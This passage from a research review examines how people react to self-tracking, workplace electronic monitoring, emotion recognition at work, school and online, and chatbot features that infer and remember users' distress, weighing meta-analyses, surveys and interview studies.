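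All 17 participants had worn their device for at least three months, on four or more days a week, so the sample left out anyone who had stopped because the scores upset them. Regular exercisers may also care more than most people about a recovery score and have more ways to respond to a bad one.

Clinical reports have the opposite selection bias, because people who sleep well and ignore their trackers do not visit sleep clinics. Baron and colleagues (2017) coined the term "orthosomnia" for a preoccupation with achieving perfect sleep data, after treating three patients whose trackers had convinced them that they slept badly. One of them still trusted her tracker after a night in a sleep laboratory had contradicted it. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. They also cannot show whether the trackers caused the worry or gave an existing worry a focus. The false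 sleep scores that made people with insomnia feel duller suggest that a tracker can at least add to the worry.

Rosman and colleagues (2024) studied a larger group of 172 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. About half used a wearable. These users were more preoccupied with their symptoms than the other patients, and about a fifth of them reacted anxiously to alerts about an irregular rhythm. The study did not assign the devices at random, so the difference in preoccupation may partly reflect that patients who already worry about their hearts have more reason to buy one. These patients also have a real illness, so an alert may require them to act in a way that a stress score of 68 does not.

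### Who gains and who suffers

On average, rating their mood for a week or two has little effect on volunteers' mood. This finding is fairly well established, at least for students. The evidence for longer periods is weaker, but De Vuyst and colleagues cite one study in which patients with major depression reported their symptoms for five months without becoming more or less depressed.

Even when the average effect is near zero, some people can feel better and others worse. In another experiment that De Vuyst and colleagues describe, participants who were not prone to negative feelings became happier over two weeks of reporting their happiness, while those who were prone to them did not benefit in the same way. This fits the distinction between reflection and rumination. However, the German students' ability to repair a bad mood did not predict whether their mood improved, so we cannot yet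 conclude that tracking helps resilient people and harms vulnerable ones.

People who want to understand their state and can act on what they learn seem most likely to gain. They include the police officers and perhaps patients who can catch mania early. There is moderate evidence that tracking makes people more aware of their state, and weaker evidence that it makes them feel better. People who already worry about what the device measures, or who treat its score as a verdict, are most likely to suffer. The evidence for this is mostly interviews, case reports and the doubtful signs of harm from MONARCA. Astill Wright and colleagues suspect that monitoring may also be risky for people who cope with depression by suppressing it, for those who experience paranoia, and in abusive relationships where one partner uses it to control the other. These concerns are reasonable, but the trials did not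 test them.

Harm would be easy to miss in this research because participants can leave. Astill Wright, Roe and colleagues, in *Dropout, Attrition, Adherence, and Compliance in Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment Studies*, combined 77 studies of 17,123 participants with depression or bipolar disorder and estimate that 28 per cent dropped out. Seventeen of the studies, nearly a quarter, did not report a dropout rate. Many people surely left because they were busy or bored, but some may have left because tracking upset them. Ruth can stop wearing her watch, but she can't opt out of her call software without leaving her job. A workplace that scores everyone will therefore include people who would have quit these studies or never joined them.

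## Meta-analyses and surveys of monitored workers

Research on monitored workers includes many of the people whom self-tracking studies miss, and it provides the largest body of quantitative data on how people respond to being observed by technology. But little of it concerns emotion, and most of it has trouble separating the effect of being observed from the effect of working for a demanding employer.

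### What employers record

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to record and analyse what people do at work. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) classifies it by how personal the data are. Call-centre software can count and time an agent's calls, data that concern only her performance. It can also log more personal data, such as her conversations with colleagues or visits to the bathroom.

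In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues class the monitoring of thoughts, feelings or physiology as the most invasive kind, but they found few studies of it. Half of the studies in Siegel, König and Lazar's *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (2022) date from 2009 or earlier. Call software that may score Ruth's tone is therefore newer and more personal than nearly all the monitoring these researchers could include.

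### More stress, no better work

The final version of Ravid and colleagues' meta-analysis, published in 2023, covers 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored people were more stressed than unmonitored people, whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

An earlier version covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. Across 21 studies, the average correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.19 after a correction for imprecise questionnaires, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.23 (the 95 per cent interval). Monitored people also seemed to do slightly better at their core tasks (a correlation of 0.11), but the larger analysis did not confirm this.

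Siegel and colleagues combined 63 studies and examined four outcomes, including counterproductive behaviour such as slacking, wasting the firm's resources or humiliating a colleague. The last column of the table gives the estimated standard deviation of the true correlation across studies.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95 per cent interval | Spread between studies |
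|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.16 |

The correlation between monitoring and stress varies so much across settings that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The spread of the correlations is larger than their average. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less stress in about a quarter of settings, and the correlation is above 0.34 in one setting in ten.

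The earlier version of Ravid and colleagues' analysis has much less spread, with most true correlations between 0.15 and 0.23. Ravid and colleagues' figure comes from comparisons with an unmonitored group, whereas Siegel and colleagues also included surveys in which employees rated how much monitoring they experienced, often on questionnaires the researchers had written themselves. Inconsistent questionnaires could explain some of the wider spread, but so could real differences between employers.

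Counting studies is less reliable than meta-analysis because it gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one. Kalischko and Riedl counted 13 studies that linked monitoring to more stress, five that found no effect and two that linked it to less stress. They also counted five studies that linked monitoring to higher job satisfaction and three that linked it to lower satisfaction, but Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was linked to lower satisfaction on average.

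Employers who monitor people to get more work out of them will probably find the performance figures disappointing. Siegel and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees focused on what the system recorded and neglected the rest. They also suggest that some employees see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate by misbehaving.

### How much stress that is

A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.22, assuming equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers. In a randomly chosen pair of one monitored and one unmonitored worker, the monitored worker would be the more stressed about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if monitoring and stress were unrelated. The interval around the correlation corresponds to a range of 53 to 60 per cent, and Ravid and colleagues' correlation of 0.19 gives 61 per cent. With a correlation of 0.11, if 50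 out of every 100 unmonitored workers are stressed enough to complain, about 59 out of every 100 monitored workers are.

Siegel and colleagues argue that such small effects probably have severe consequences, because employees may be monitored for hours a day over many years. That would follow if the stress kept building up. But many of the workers in field studies had presumably been monitored for a long time already, so their answers should reflect much of any build-up. A small average effect can still matter to a large employer. If monitoring causes the difference, a firm that monitors 10,000 people has roughly 900 more stressed employees than it would without monitoring.

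### Purpose, openness and control

Ravid and colleagues had limited evidence for their conclusion that monitoring is stressful in every form. In the earlier version of their meta-analysis, the correlation with stress was 0.15 when employers used monitoring to appraise performance, 0.16 when they used it for safety or administration, and 0.19 when they gave no reason. These figures hardly differ, but the one for safety and administration comes from only four studies and is compatible with no effect. No study of monitoring meant to help staff develop had measured stress. This is a serious gap, because people who imagined a sales job in Schlund and Zitek's research expected noticeably more autonomy under an algorithm when its purpose was to help them develop.

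Monitoring the person, for instance by video or location tracking, correlated slightly more strongly with stress (0.22) than monitoring tasks did (0.17), but the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, monitoring feelings might be even more stressful, though that is an extrapolation.

The evidence on transparency is better, although it mostly concerns attitudes. When employers told workers more about the monitoring, the workers had more positive attitudes overall (0.24), including more satisfaction and a stronger sense that the organisation supported them. Only two studies had examined whether transparency also reduces stress, too few for Ravid and colleagues to analyse. Kalischko and Riedl list five studies in which monitoring had less effect on stress when employers announced it thoroughly beforehand, so transparency may well reduce stress too.

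Control over when and how the monitoring happens also seems to help. Workers with more control thought the monitoring was fairer (0.26) and felt it invaded their privacy less (−0.15). SSHRC's *Workplace surveillance and remote work*, a Canadian evidence brief, links control over one's data and clear reasons for collecting it to more trust and less stress.

Who receives the data also matters. In *Who's watching you?*, Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025) gave 886 people descriptions of monitored workplaces. People reported more anxiety about evaluation and a greater invasion of privacy when managers had access to the data, according to *Article published* (2025), a notice from the researchers' university, FAU. Evaluation apprehension predicts this result. Even so, Wolff and colleagues conclude that the social characteristics of the workplace had only limited influence on how people saw the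 monitoring.

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave workers feedback, and −0.02 when it gave none. If the feedback caused the difference, this would be alarming for any product that displays a score. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces, so the comparison may show only that jobs are more stressful than experiments.

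### What surveys add

Large surveys cover a wider range of jobs than the meta-analyses, which rely heavily on call centres and students. In a survey by the American Psychological Association (2024), 44 per cent of American workers said that, to their knowledge, their employer used technology to monitor them. Of these, 51 per cent typically felt tense or stressed during the workday, compared with 38 per cent of the others, some of whom may have been monitored without knowing it. The gap corresponds to a d of about 0.33. The association's *Worries about artificial intelligence, surveillance at work* reported a year earlier that 39 per cent of monitored workers and 22 per cent of unmonitored ones had felt emotionally exhausted in the past month.

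Many monitored workers also saw benefits. In the 2024 survey, 61 per cent said that monitoring helped them stay focused, and the same share said it helped ensure that unseen work was rewarded. Among senior managers, 77 per cent said that monitoring improved their experience of work, compared with 47 per cent of front-line staff. Reactions also varied with psychological safety, which roughly means feeling able to speak up and take risks at work without suffering for it. Among workers with more psychological safety, 26 per cent said that monitoring made them anxious, compared with 57 per cent of those with less. People may worry far less about the same software if they trust whoever sees the results, although anxious people may also be slower to feel safe.

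*Workplace Monitoring* (Hayes, Northup and Richardson, 2025) reports that nearly a third of almost 38,000 workers in 34 markets felt that their employers watched them constantly. Those who did also reported more stress and lower productivity. But workers can also feel watched by a manager who uses no monitoring software.

*Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move* (Glavin, Bierman and Schieman, 2024), a Canadian survey of 3,508 workers, is the most useful survey for explaining the stress. Workers who perceived more surveillance were more distressed, and greater job pressure, less autonomy and a sense of violated privacy fully accounted for this link. Resentment at losing privacy or autonomy is an effect of being observed, but job pressure often comes from how managers use the data. For example, if a manager uses it to demand more calls per hour, the agent suffers from the extra calls.

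*Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*, the LPE Project's summary of American survey research, reports that workers under more intensive productivity monitoring were more anxious, but also more likely to have to work at unsafe speeds and to suffer a serious injury. Having to work at unsafe speeds is a good reason to be anxious even without monitoring, so the monitoring itself may not explain all of the anxiety.

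Glavin and colleagues also found that surveillance had a positive direct link with job satisfaction, which offset the harm done through greater pressure, less autonomy and less privacy. Perhaps some workers like having a record of their effort, as the American survey answers about unseen work suggest.

### Does monitoring cause the stress?

The American Psychological Association warns that its data cannot show that monitoring causes stress. Harsh employers may monitor more of their staff. Suppose that 100 people work for harsh employers, who monitor 70 of them, and 100 work for kinder employers, who monitor 30. If 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second are stressed, whether or not they are monitored, then 51 per cent of all monitored workers are stressed, compared with 39 per cent of unmonitored workers, even though monitoring has no effect on stress.

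| | Monitored | Stressed, of those monitored | Not monitored | Stressed, of those not monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh employers | 70 | 42 | 30 | 18 |
| Kinder employers | 30 | 9 | 70 | 21 |
| All | 100 | 51 | 100 | 39 |

In this invented example, monitoring has no effect on anyone, but 51 per cent of monitored workers are stressed, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. The gap in the real survey was almost the same. It is also plausible for stress to be twice as common in one group of workers as in another. In the same survey, 52 per cent of people who worried that their pay had not kept up with inflation felt tense at work, compared with 26 per cent of those who did not.

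Even a kind employer may introduce monitoring together with other changes. Siegel and colleagues note that simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor, and that researchers have not examined how monitoring combines with performance-related pay. The effects of a dull job or a harsh bonus scheme may therefore be mistaken for effects of monitoring in field studies. Performance targets may also confound the results. Monitoring correlated at −0.25 with job satisfaction where people had to meet a target and at −0.08 where they did not, but the first figure is based on just 120 people, and targets made no clear difference to stress.

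Surveys also tend to measure both monitoring and stress from the same person's answers. After a bad week, a worker may remember every time her manager mentioned the recordings, while a contented colleague has forgotten them. Their answers would make monitoring look stressful even though their employer monitors them equally.

Experiments with random assignment can avoid all three problems. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.00 (interval −0.11 to 0.10) in 13 laboratory samples and 0.16 (interval 0.10 to 0.23) in 21 field samples. They conclude that laboratories probably underestimate the effect, because participants often have no salary at stake and the tasks can be trivial (in one experiment, students spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box).

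The same figures could equally mean that field studies overestimate the effect, because they also measure the effects of harsh employers and targets. Both explanations are probably partly right. Monitoring that can lose someone money or a job plausibly adds some stress, but the field figure probably exaggerates how much stress comes from the monitoring itself.

### A system that ignores the circumstances

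In a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking. Van Zoonen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, three times surveyed the same 435 European crowdworkers, who take on small jobs through online platforms. Those who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, thought they were treated less fairly and worried more about privacy. These judgements helped explain whether they intended to comply with, alter or resist the surveillance.

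Surveying people in three waves makes one bad day less likely to affect all of a person's answers. But someone on a badly run platform could still report heavy surveillance and low trust in every wave. The study's outcomes were intentions, so it cannot show whether surveillance made anyone more distressed.

Its most useful idea is decontextualisation, where a system judges data about people's work without the circumstances that explain it. Schlund and Zitek's participants feared that algorithms would do something similar. When crowdworkers perceived more decontextualisation, surveillance did more damage to their trust and sense of fairness but raised fewer concerns about privacy. Presumably, a system that knows little about people intrudes less on their privacy but is more likely to misjudge them.

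If so, developers of mental-state modelling face a trade-off between fairness and privacy. Ruth's call software would score her Tuesday call more fairly if it accounted for her being unwell that week. But this would require data about her health, which she may want to keep from her employer even more than she wants a fair score.

### What applies to someone who chose the product

A person who buys a stress-scoring watch for herself has no manager who can use it to raise her targets or cut her pay. The job pressure that Glavin and colleagues found should therefore be absent, and she has the control that makes monitoring more acceptable to employees. In some ways she is more like the laboratory participants, who also volunteered, could leave and had little to lose, than like a call-centre agent. On average, monitoring did not make those participants more stressed, but they were monitored only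 briefly, and presumably few of them had a machine interpreting their feelings.

The findings about privacy, fairness and openness should carry over better to chatbot users, because these findings do not depend on a wage. Like crowdworkers, chatbot users may resent inferences that ignore their circumstances. They may also know less about the modelling than employees whose firm told them about it.

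Some users are freer to leave than others. A user may hesitate to abandon a chatbot that holds two years of her history, and a watch from her insurer may affect her premium. The more power the recipient of her data has over her, the more relevant the workplace evidence becomes.

Unlike most workplace systems, consumer products can also keep monitoring people after the shift ends. A call-center agent who hates her call software at least gets a rest from it in the evening. Ravid and colleagues note that researchers have yet to examine how monitoring during breaks and other non-work periods affects people's ability to recover. This may be the most important open question about a watch that its owner wears to bed.

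## Interviews and surveys about emotion recognition at work, at school and online

The meta-analyses of workplace monitoring mostly cover systems that record what people do, not systems meant to detect what they feel. Most research on how people respond to emotion recognition consists of interviews and written answers. Many participants have never knowingly been subject to it, so they can only say what they expect. These studies can show what people do with their faces and voices when they think software is reading them, and why, but they can't measure how much harm emotion recognition does.

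### Workers who have lived with it

For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employer used software to infer their emotions: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine knew of no such software at work, so the researchers asked them to imagine it, for example by picturing the cameras already in their workplace detecting their moods.

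One of the customer service representatives, a Black woman, said that software monitored her calls live and sent her a prompt if it rated her as not perky enough: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She had to sound cheerful even with openly racist customers, and she said that the system drained her. The healthcare aide, also a Black woman, described similar abuse from patients. Workers who face such abuse have to make more effort to sound as warm as their colleagues. But racist abuse is exhausting with or without monitoring, so it is hard to isolate the software's effect from these accounts.

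One teacher's employer analysed her voice and face while she taught remotely, and used the results to assess her performance. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and worried that her face would show it, so she lowered her voice and controlled her expression. Workers usually perform emotional labour because the job demands it, but she also did it to keep her opinions to herself. Roemmich and colleagues see this as a way of protecting privacy, because an employer who sees only a worker's outward expression doesn't learn what she really feels. Software that claims to detect the feeling behind the expression threatens that protection, even if the claim is false.

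Believing the claim can also lead workers to try to control what they feel. The teacher said teenagers would tell her she looked fat or ask whether she had a boyfriend, and that her employer would investigate if she got heated one day. She came to feel that she was not allowed even to have negative emotions at work. The healthcare aide found it overwhelming that she could not feel what she wanted to.

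In Hochschild's terms, the software was pushing both women from surface acting towards deep acting. They described this change as a burden, though it might have been expected to help them, because deep acting is only weakly linked to poor wellbeing in the meta-analyses. Perhaps deep acting is easier for people who choose it as a technique than for people who fear that a machine will detect that they are faking. Two interviews are too few to settle this, but they are a reason to doubt that the earlier findings apply to emotion recognition.

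Some of what the six described came from how managers used the data rather than from being observed. A man whose call centre analysed webcam recordings said that staff had to sign a consent form to keep their jobs. A colleague's performance review, based partly on emotion tracking, suggested dissatisfaction, and managers began to doubt whether the colleague was up to the role. The healthcare aide told of a pregnant colleague who felt forced to reveal her pregnancy when her employer questioned her about her negative emotions, and who eventually left. People who have seen such things happen to a colleague have good reason to worry, so the "sense of... worrying" that the man at the call centre described may have come from either the watching or its consequences.

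The researchers had advertised for workers who knew of monitoring in general, which made it less likely that only opponents of emotion recognition would volunteer. Still, six people are too few to show how common these experiences are. The group also excluded workers who had never noticed the software, and they may have been less troubled by it.

Larger samples exist only for workplace technology in general. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British think tank, surveyed more than 6,000 people, and TechSpot reports that wellbeing tended to be worse among those more exposed to cameras and wearable trackers, to AI software, or to robots and other automated machines. The institute (2024) also describes systems that combine inferred emotions with other data and can make automated decisions about shifts, pay and performance ratings. According to Trust for London's summary of the institute's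 research, employers often introduce tracking to reduce stress and anxiety, but the tracking can make both worse.

Rehfeldt (2024), in *Fitness Wearables, AI Linked to Reduced Employee Wellness*, calls this research preliminary and describes the link as a correlation. The result for robots is another reason for caution, because a robot that moves boxes does not usually monitor anyone's mood. Something other than observation, such as a faster pace or fear of losing one's job, probably explains part of the pattern for trackers too.

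### Workers who imagine it

The nine workers who imagined emotion recognition had many of the same worries as the six who had experienced it. A social worker expected that she would have to watch her own reactions, attend to her clients and guard against the software all at once. An immigration officer feared that it would expose colleagues who privately disagreed with new policies. These fears have some basis, because one of the nine, a manager, thought the software could help employers "build a case" against a worker they wanted to dismiss.

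The social worker did not mind her employer asking how she felt in a staff survey, because she could choose whether to answer. Another participant, a teacher, said software might show that she was really happy in her job, and she didn't think anybody needed to know that either. Neither objection depends on a bad result, which fits the theory that people resent losing control over what others know. It also suggests that some people would still object if employers promised never to punish anyone for a low score.

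*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion AI Use in the Workplace* (Corvite et al., 2023) reports a larger survey, with written answers from 395 American adults. Respondents first rated how comfortable they would be if their employer detected their emotions for each of 14 purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness early, then described any benefits and risks in their own words. All of them were responding to imagined systems, regardless of their own experience at work. About a quarter were additional recruits who were people of colour, were trans or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness, so the percentages do not exactly represent the American public.

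Almost a third (32 per cent) saw no benefit to themselves. These were the most common hopes and fears:

| Hope | Share who mentioned it | Fear | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for their wellbeing | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Early detection of illness | 15.9% | Wrong readings | 36% |
| Help with workload and performance | 15.4% | Unfair decisions about jobs, pay or benefits | 33.4% |
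| A safer workplace | 10.9% | Bias against disadvantaged groups | 15.9% |

The purposes described in the survey suggested many of these hopes to respondents and none of the fears, yet the fears were more common. This makes the negative answers more convincing, although some respondents may have been reacting against purposes they found sinister.

Respondents were not asked whether they would change their behaviour or feelings to suit the software, but 7.6 per cent said that they would, and others might too. Like the monitored teacher, one of the 7.6 per cent would perform to protect her privacy. She said she would fake a smile because she would not want her employer to know her mental state unless she chose to reveal it.

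### People with mental health conditions

Some of the most hopeful answers came from people with mental health conditions. One respondent thought a system might notice a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder before they did and let them act sooner. Another, who had bipolar depression, expected to find more ways to cope at home and at work. A third hoped to get care without facing the stigma of asking for it.

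Others with such conditions were afraid. One worried that a computer's mistake could lead to involuntary detention in a psychiatric ward. A Black woman with several mental health conditions said that employers discriminate even where the law forbids it, and that she could not take that risk. She wanted medical professionals to deal with mental health.

The person with obsessive-compulsive disorder wanted to receive the warning personally, while the woman who feared discrimination objected to her employer receiving it, so their answers conflict less than they seem to. The people who could benefit most from early detection may also be harmed most if their employer finds out. Sending the result only to the worker would keep much of the benefit and remove much of the fear, but it would not help those who hoped the software would tell their employer for them.

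Two other answers describe harms that would remain. A respondent with several health conditions said that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health". A disabled respondent expected to put enormous energy into imitating expressions others consider normal, even when alone in the office, and to be less productive because of it. Software that compares everyone with a typical face or voice is likely to require the most effort from people whose natural expressions are unusual.

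Another respondent described a form of reactivity. She thought a reading could, at an inconvenient moment, draw people's attention to feelings they had not been thinking about, and she considered this a drawback even when the software was accurate.

### Social media users

Social media companies cannot usually fire their users, so interviews with users help show how much of the worry about emotion recognition depends on an employer's involvement. In *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss (2020) interviewed 13 Americans who had posted about both good and bad events in their lives. They asked the participants to imagine that a site was inferring their emotions from those posts.

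Most participants reacted badly. Many said that they would post less, write more vaguely or leave altogether, and one said it would be hard not to "try to game it in some way". Those who said they would leave may not do so, because users often already thought they had little privacy on these sites and stayed for their friends. Vaguer posts seem more likely, since some participants already wrote that way to protect themselves. Users who write vaguely about a bad week may also get less support from their friends, even if the site never acts on its inferences.

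Participants disagreed about whether being observed was itself the problem. One did not think it would harm her "just sitting here knowing that's happening", but thought some uses of the information could. Another was not generally bothered by predictions of her emotions, but would be if someone with direct power over her acted on them. A third said that emotion detection was an invasion of privacy whether its purpose was good or bad. Some people would therefore probably be content with limits on how the information is used, while others would still object to their emotions being inferred at all.

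Four of the 13 participants were not greatly troubled, one of them because she posted nothing controversial. Such people may be more common than they were in this sample, since several participants already had privacy concerns. But in a British survey by McStay that Andalibi and Buss cite, 50.6 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with emotion recognition. Another 30.6 per cent would accept it if the data were anonymous, and only 8.2 per cent were comfortable with inferences linked to them personally. A system that models one user's mental state over time has to make the kind of personally linked inferences that only this last group accepted.

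### Accurate readings can also be unwelcome

Over a third of the respondents in the survey by Corvite and colleagues feared that emotion recognition would be inaccurate. *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* gives some support for this fear. In that study, 15 office workers at a technology company used an emotion-reading tool for a day and kept a diary of their feelings. The tool's readings did not fully agree with the diaries, and adding information about what people were doing at work raised the agreement only to 58.6 per cent.

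For *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed social media users about hypothetical emotion recognition. Many said that high accuracy would make them uncomfortable, and some saw it as a threat to their agency and personal growth. Others doubted that software could detect inner feelings at all.

People can reasonably hold both fears. A worker may lose a promotion because the software wrongly labels her angry. If the label is correct, she can no longer decide who knows about her anger. Prégent (2026), a philosopher, argues that greater accuracy does not straightforwardly justify using emotion recognition and may sometimes be a reason for regulators to restrict it. On this view, some social goods depend on people being able to choose which emotions they express. Ruth's politeness to an irritating customer is a plausible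 example, because it is a courtesy only if she can keep her irritation to herself.

### Pupils who hold back

Pupils have little say in what their school installs, whereas adults can at least look for another employer. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, organisations use or test emotion-reading software in classrooms to detect boredom or disruption. Many American schools also use software that scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts or devices, partly to find signs of self-harm. Pupils may know about this software but not which words trigger an alert.

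In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, 58 per cent of pupils agreed they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone was monitoring their online activity. Eighty per cent said they were more careful about what they searched for. Unlike most evidence about social media, these answers concern software that pupils knew about and describe present behaviour.

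The first statement weakens the result because it included the reason for holding back, so pupils only had to agree. A pupil who avoids writing personal things on a school laptop for several reasons might well have said yes. The survey also asked about monitoring in general, which can include blocking games or catching rule-breakers, so it cannot measure how much pupils hold back because software looks for distress.

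Even so, the finding is a problem for schools that use the software to protect pupils. A pupil who is thinking about self-harm has more reason than most to be careful about what she types. If she stops searching for help on her school laptop, the software will miss her, and she may get less help than she would have without it. It is unknown how often this happens, and the software may also alert a school to a pupil who would otherwise have told nobody.

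Pupils and students may also doubt the results of such systems. Grill and Andalibi cite a study of emotion recognition in education in which students questioned the technology's accuracy, though the survey had not asked about it.

### When people welcome it

People tend to approve of monitoring when they share its purpose. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a production team leader who worked among dangerous machinery and could see the point of software that detects fatigue. Trust for London also reports that measuring tiredness can help to reduce accidents. But the team leader worried that software would misread her emotions, because other people already thought she looked stern or upset when she was happy.

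Some people also hope that a machine will be fairer than a person. A transgender East Asian woman looking for work told Corvite and colleagues that emotion recognition might help her if it avoided employers' biases. *Emotional AI and the future of wellbeing in the post-pandemic workplace* (Mantello and Ho, 2023) cites research in which women in male-dominated Asian workplaces largely favoured automated management for a similar reason. That research concerned automated management in general, and the software could have its own biases. Still, people who already face a prejudiced manager may feel they have less to lose from being scored.

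The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Half Human, Half Machine* (Henkel et al., 2020), a study of 2,459 service calls at a call centre where some employees had software that recognised customers' emotions and helped them respond. These employees were better at improving customers' moods than a control group without the software, and this success made the employees themselves feel better. However, using the software also caused them stress, which made them feel worse.

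This is a field study of a working system, so it deserves more weight here than people's answers about imagined systems. It shows that emotion recognition can make a call-centre job easier in one respect. Being told that a customer is growing anxious would be very different for Ruth from being told that she herself sounds irritable. The study does not show how workers feel when the software reads their own emotions, and its findings on wellbeing concern the employees, not the customers.

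Software that infers customers' emotions can easily be used to monitor workers too. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) analysed 86 US patent applications, filed between 1998 and 2020, that mentioned inferring the emotions of workers or job candidates. The systems most often monitored both sides of a conversation between a customer and a company representative. Inventors of customer service and sales chat systems often presented them as tools for monitoring customers, but many of the systems also included features for monitoring staff.

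Patent applications describe products that inventors imagine selling, and companies never build many of them. But the applications give workers a reason to ask what else a helpful tool can do. An employee who benefits from seeing a customer's emotion score may not know whether her manager can see a score for her own emotions.

### What expected harm can show

Roemmich and colleagues found similar themes among workers who had experienced emotion recognition and those who had imagined it. Both groups described worry, guarded expressions and damaged trust. This similarity made the researchers more confident in the imagined accounts, and it is reasonable support for the kinds of harm people expect. It doesn't show much about how severe the harm is or how long it lasts, because someone who worries once a month and someone who worries on every call can both mention worry.

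Corvite and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to act much as they say they would in imagined situations. That may hold for first reactions, but it is less convincing for reactions in the second year. The Finnish households' reactions to cameras levelled off mainly because people found ways to avoid the sensors. Nobody has followed workers like the teacher and the healthcare aide long enough to find out whether their reactions would level off too.

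Expecting an employer's software to read one's mood can also be harmful in itself, even if the software only counts calls. The people in these interviews imagined such a system for an hour or two, and an employee who hears a rumour about one has to keep imagining it at work. The interviewees' answers may therefore be a fair guide to the weeks after an announcement, when staff know that a system is coming but not what it measures.

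Studies in which people imagine being monitored also include people whom studies of monitored workers leave out. In the survey by Corvite and colleagues, 3.5 per cent said they would refuse emotion recognition, for instance by quitting or turning down a job. If they did, a later survey of the remaining staff would show a calmer workforce, partly because the people who minded most had left.

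## How people respond to chatbots that infer and remember their state

Most of the people in those interviews had to imagine software that read their emotions. The leading chatbots already do this, at least for signs of serious distress, though many users don't know it. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Some users protested angrily when chatbots began to answer their emotional messages differently. Yet people often tell chatbots things they would not tell another person, which is odd if they are uneasy about software reading their emotions.

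### What the companies have deployed

ChatGPT uses safety summaries to connect warning signs from separate conversations. Suppose Ruth writes on Thursday that she can't see the point of any of it, and on Sunday asks an ordinary question about her medicines. A model trained for safety reasoning may have written a short factual note about Thursday's conversation. If so, ChatGPT can answer Sunday's question more carefully, for example by leaving out harmful details or pointing her towards support. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39 per cent in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm risk emerged over several conversations. Its announcement does not mention a way for users to read or correct the notes.

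In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI concludes that they are generally accurate, but the same factuality average could come from many small errors or a few serious ones. If the scale starts at 1, two-thirds of the notes might have lost one point each for a small error, or one in six might have been completely wrong and the rest perfect. A completely wrong note could lead ChatGPT to treat a user as a danger to herself, and she would not know why.

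OpenAI also compared everyday chats with and without the notes and found no meaningful difference in which answers users preferred, so the notes don't seem to make ordinary conversations worse. The comparison doesn't show how people feel about having such notes kept on them, because the users presumably did not know which answers drew on a note.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in the same month, lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact and suggests ways to start that conversation herself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that says self-harm came up and encourages them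 to check in, but gives no details of the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

Users have more control over this than workers have over most monitoring, since they choose the recipient in advance and receive a warning before any message goes out. But the warning comes in the middle of a crisis, and someone who confided in ChatGPT because no person was listening may stop writing when she learns that her contact might be notified. Others may be relieved. No published study seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

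Many users may not have heard of the feature yet. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) opened a new account in September and saw no mention of it. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice and that it had seen "good adoption", but gave no figures.

The psychologists NPR consulted were divided. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, said that people in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and she was not sure a chatbot could help them overcome that belief. Trusted Contact may therefore work best for people who already have someone to confide in.

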